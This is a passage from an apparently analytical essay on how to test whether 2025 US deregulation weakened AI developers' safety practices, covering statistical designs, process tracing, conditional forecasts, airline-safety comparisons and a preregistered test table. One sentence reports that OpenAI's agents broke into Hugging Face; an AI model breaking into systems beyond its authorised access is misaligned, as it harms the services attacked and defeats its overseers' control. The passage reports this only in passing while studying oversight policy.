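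Measuring the same six companies every month would not add any arrangements. Splitting eight developers evenly would give 70 arrangements and a minimum p-value of about 0.014, but the two extra companies would probably resemble the leading ones even less. Testing several indicators would also make a false positive more likely. If researchers ran six independent tests at the 0.05 level, they would have a 26% chance of at least one positive result even if the policy had no effect.

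The calculation also assumes that the labels were assigned at random, but the exposed companies have the most capable models. Even a p-value of 0.05 could therefore reflect capability instead of policy.

### Whether practices changed again after June 2026

A researcher could look for a reversal after the executive order of June 2, 2026. If developers became less careful because the government reduced its oversight, they should have become more careful when it partly restored it. Few confounders would lower an indicator in early 2025 and raise it again in mid-2026.

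The design assumes that nothing else made developers more careful at the same time, but the danger itself may have done so. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than six weeks after the order. The design also assumes that practices can recover quickly. A company that closed a safety team in 2025 might need a year to rebuild it, so the lack of a rebound would not show that deregulation was harmless.

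It is hard to tell how much stricter rules improve safety when other things change at the same time. In 1978, the government tightened safety rules for commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft. Their passenger fatality rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Rose thought the rules appeared to have had a dramatic effect, but Savage gave most of the credit to larger turboprop aircraft, which grew from 23% of the commuter fleet in 1978 to 72% in 1994.

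The June order's effect might be easier to recognize in how long the government has access to models. If these access periods varied widely before June and then clustered just below the order's 30-day limit, the order would be the obvious explanation, because differences in models' abilities would not cause that clustering. This would show that developers respond to federal policy even when it is voluntary, but not that their response made anyone safer.

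### Evidence from inside the companies

Process tracing follows the steps between a cause and its supposed effect inside an organization. For the 2025 deregulation, the steps might be:

- managers knew that the federal duty had ended, or expected it to end
- this influenced their decision about a safety test or a new hire
- the company then took fewer precautions
- the missing precaution left a danger in place.

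If a manager wrote in a February 2025 email that they were canceling a red-team test because the Commerce Department no longer required the results, that would be strong evidence for the second step. Political scientists call such evidence a smoking gun. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence against that step, since managers rarely write down all their reasons.

Proof that the company had already decided to drop the test would count strongly against a policy effect if the decision came early enough. December 2024 would be too late, because managers already expected the revocation by then. A budget from spring 2024 that left out the test, before the Republican platform promised the revocation, would be much more convincing. So would evidence that the people who planned the tests had never considered the federal duty.

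Even conclusive evidence would cover only one decision at one company. If the canceled test duplicated another, the fourth step would not hold and the risk might not have changed.

In a 1986 union survey of airline pilots, 10% said that airlines frequently pressured them to fly with broken equipment when the rules did not allow it, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. Savage cautioned that the union was not an unbiased source. But he and a colleague also found that pilots at airlines that were losing money were more likely to believe deregulation had harmed safety, and a bias shared by all union members cannot easily explain that difference. A survey of AI safety researchers could likewise compare companies or teams instead of relying on the average answer.

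Congress may be the best source of internal documents in 2027. The Democrats' planned oversight covers AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there would be. Requests about incidents might not turn up canceled tests, so committees would need to ask separately for test plans and budgets from 2024 and 2025. Democrats also have a political interest in blaming Trump's policy, but it would be harder for them to select only the damaging records if they asked every developer for the same ones and published the request.

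Whistleblowers can tell investigators which records to ask for. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for them and for outside evaluators. But an employee may know only one part of a decision, or may have left after a quarrel. Companies write securities filings such as Anthropic's S-1 to inform investors about the business, and are unlikely to use them to explain why they dropped a particular test.

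Court records can be more detailed because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Documents from Legion's suit over the June 2026 model restrictions might show why officials acted when they did, which would help separate the effect of the order from that of Mythos. But judges may keep commercial or classified material secret.

### Conditional forecasts

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the probability of an outcome by a certain date under one policy and then under another. The difference between the two estimates may not reflect only the policy's effect, because forecasters can also infer other things about the world from the fact that a law passed.

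Suppose, using invented figures, that next year's AI models are equally likely to be dangerous or fairly harmless. Congress would pass a strict law in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones. Without the law, the chance of a serious incident is 10% with dangerous models and 2% with harmless ones, and the law would cut either figure by a fifth. A perfectly accurate forecaster would give a 6.7% chance of an incident if the law passes and 3.6% if it does not. The law would appear to nearly double the risk, even though it reduces it, because Congress is more likely to pass it when models are dangerous.

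Forecasters could instead consider a policy change that would happen for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous AI is. The outcome of SpaceXAI's challenge to a California disclosure law depends mainly on the First Amendment. Experts could therefore estimate how much outside testing will happen in 2028 if a broad ruling strikes down the state's safety disclosure duties, and how much if those duties survive.

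Nobody can check both halves of a conditional forecast, because only one of the conditions will come true. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder still to check, but questions about testing time or unauthorized access by AI agents would produce some results within a year or two. Agreement among experts may also be weak evidence if they have all read the same few reports.

### Tests to fix in advance for 2027

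Researchers should publish their tests before Congress or the courts obtain new records. The tests below are one possible set. Their thresholds are judgments, and "six developers" means six that the researchers name in advance.

| Test | Data source | Threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of technical staff, first half of 2024 to second half of 2025 | Payroll records | Changes by at least one-fifth, in the same direction, at five of six developers | A fall supports harm from deregulation and a rise counts against it |
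| Loss-of-control tests for each biology test, 2024 to the year from July 2025 | System cards and internal test plans | Changes by at least a quarter, in the same direction, at five of six developers | A fall supports harm and a rise counts against it |
| Median delay between release and system card, 2024 to 2025 | Public release and publication dates | The change differs by at least seven days between American and other developers | A larger increase at American developers supports harm and a smaller one counts against it |
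| Length of government access before release | CAISI records and system cards, January 2026 to June 2027 | Share of access periods lasting 25 to 30 days rises from below one-quarter to above one-half after June 2, 2026 | Clustering supports an influence of federal policy, and its absence is weak evidence against one |
| Reasons for weaker precautions | Subpoenaed documents and court records | Dated records from at least two developers | Citing the end of the federal duty supports harm, and decisions made before the repeal promise count against it |

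The staffing test may be the easiest to start. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could already use public sources to estimate how many researchers there are and how compute is distributed, although only payroll records are likely to show who worked on safety.

Requiring five of six developers to cross a threshold is fairly demanding. If each had an even chance of crossing it in a given direction for unrelated reasons, at least five would do so 11% of the time, and at least four would do so 34% of the time.

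Researchers should also decide beforehand how to treat missing data. A developer that refuses to share its payroll records may be hiding a cut, or its lawyers may refuse all such requests, so researchers should count the refusal as no result. If fewer than five of the six developers supply records, researchers should not lower the threshold to get a result.
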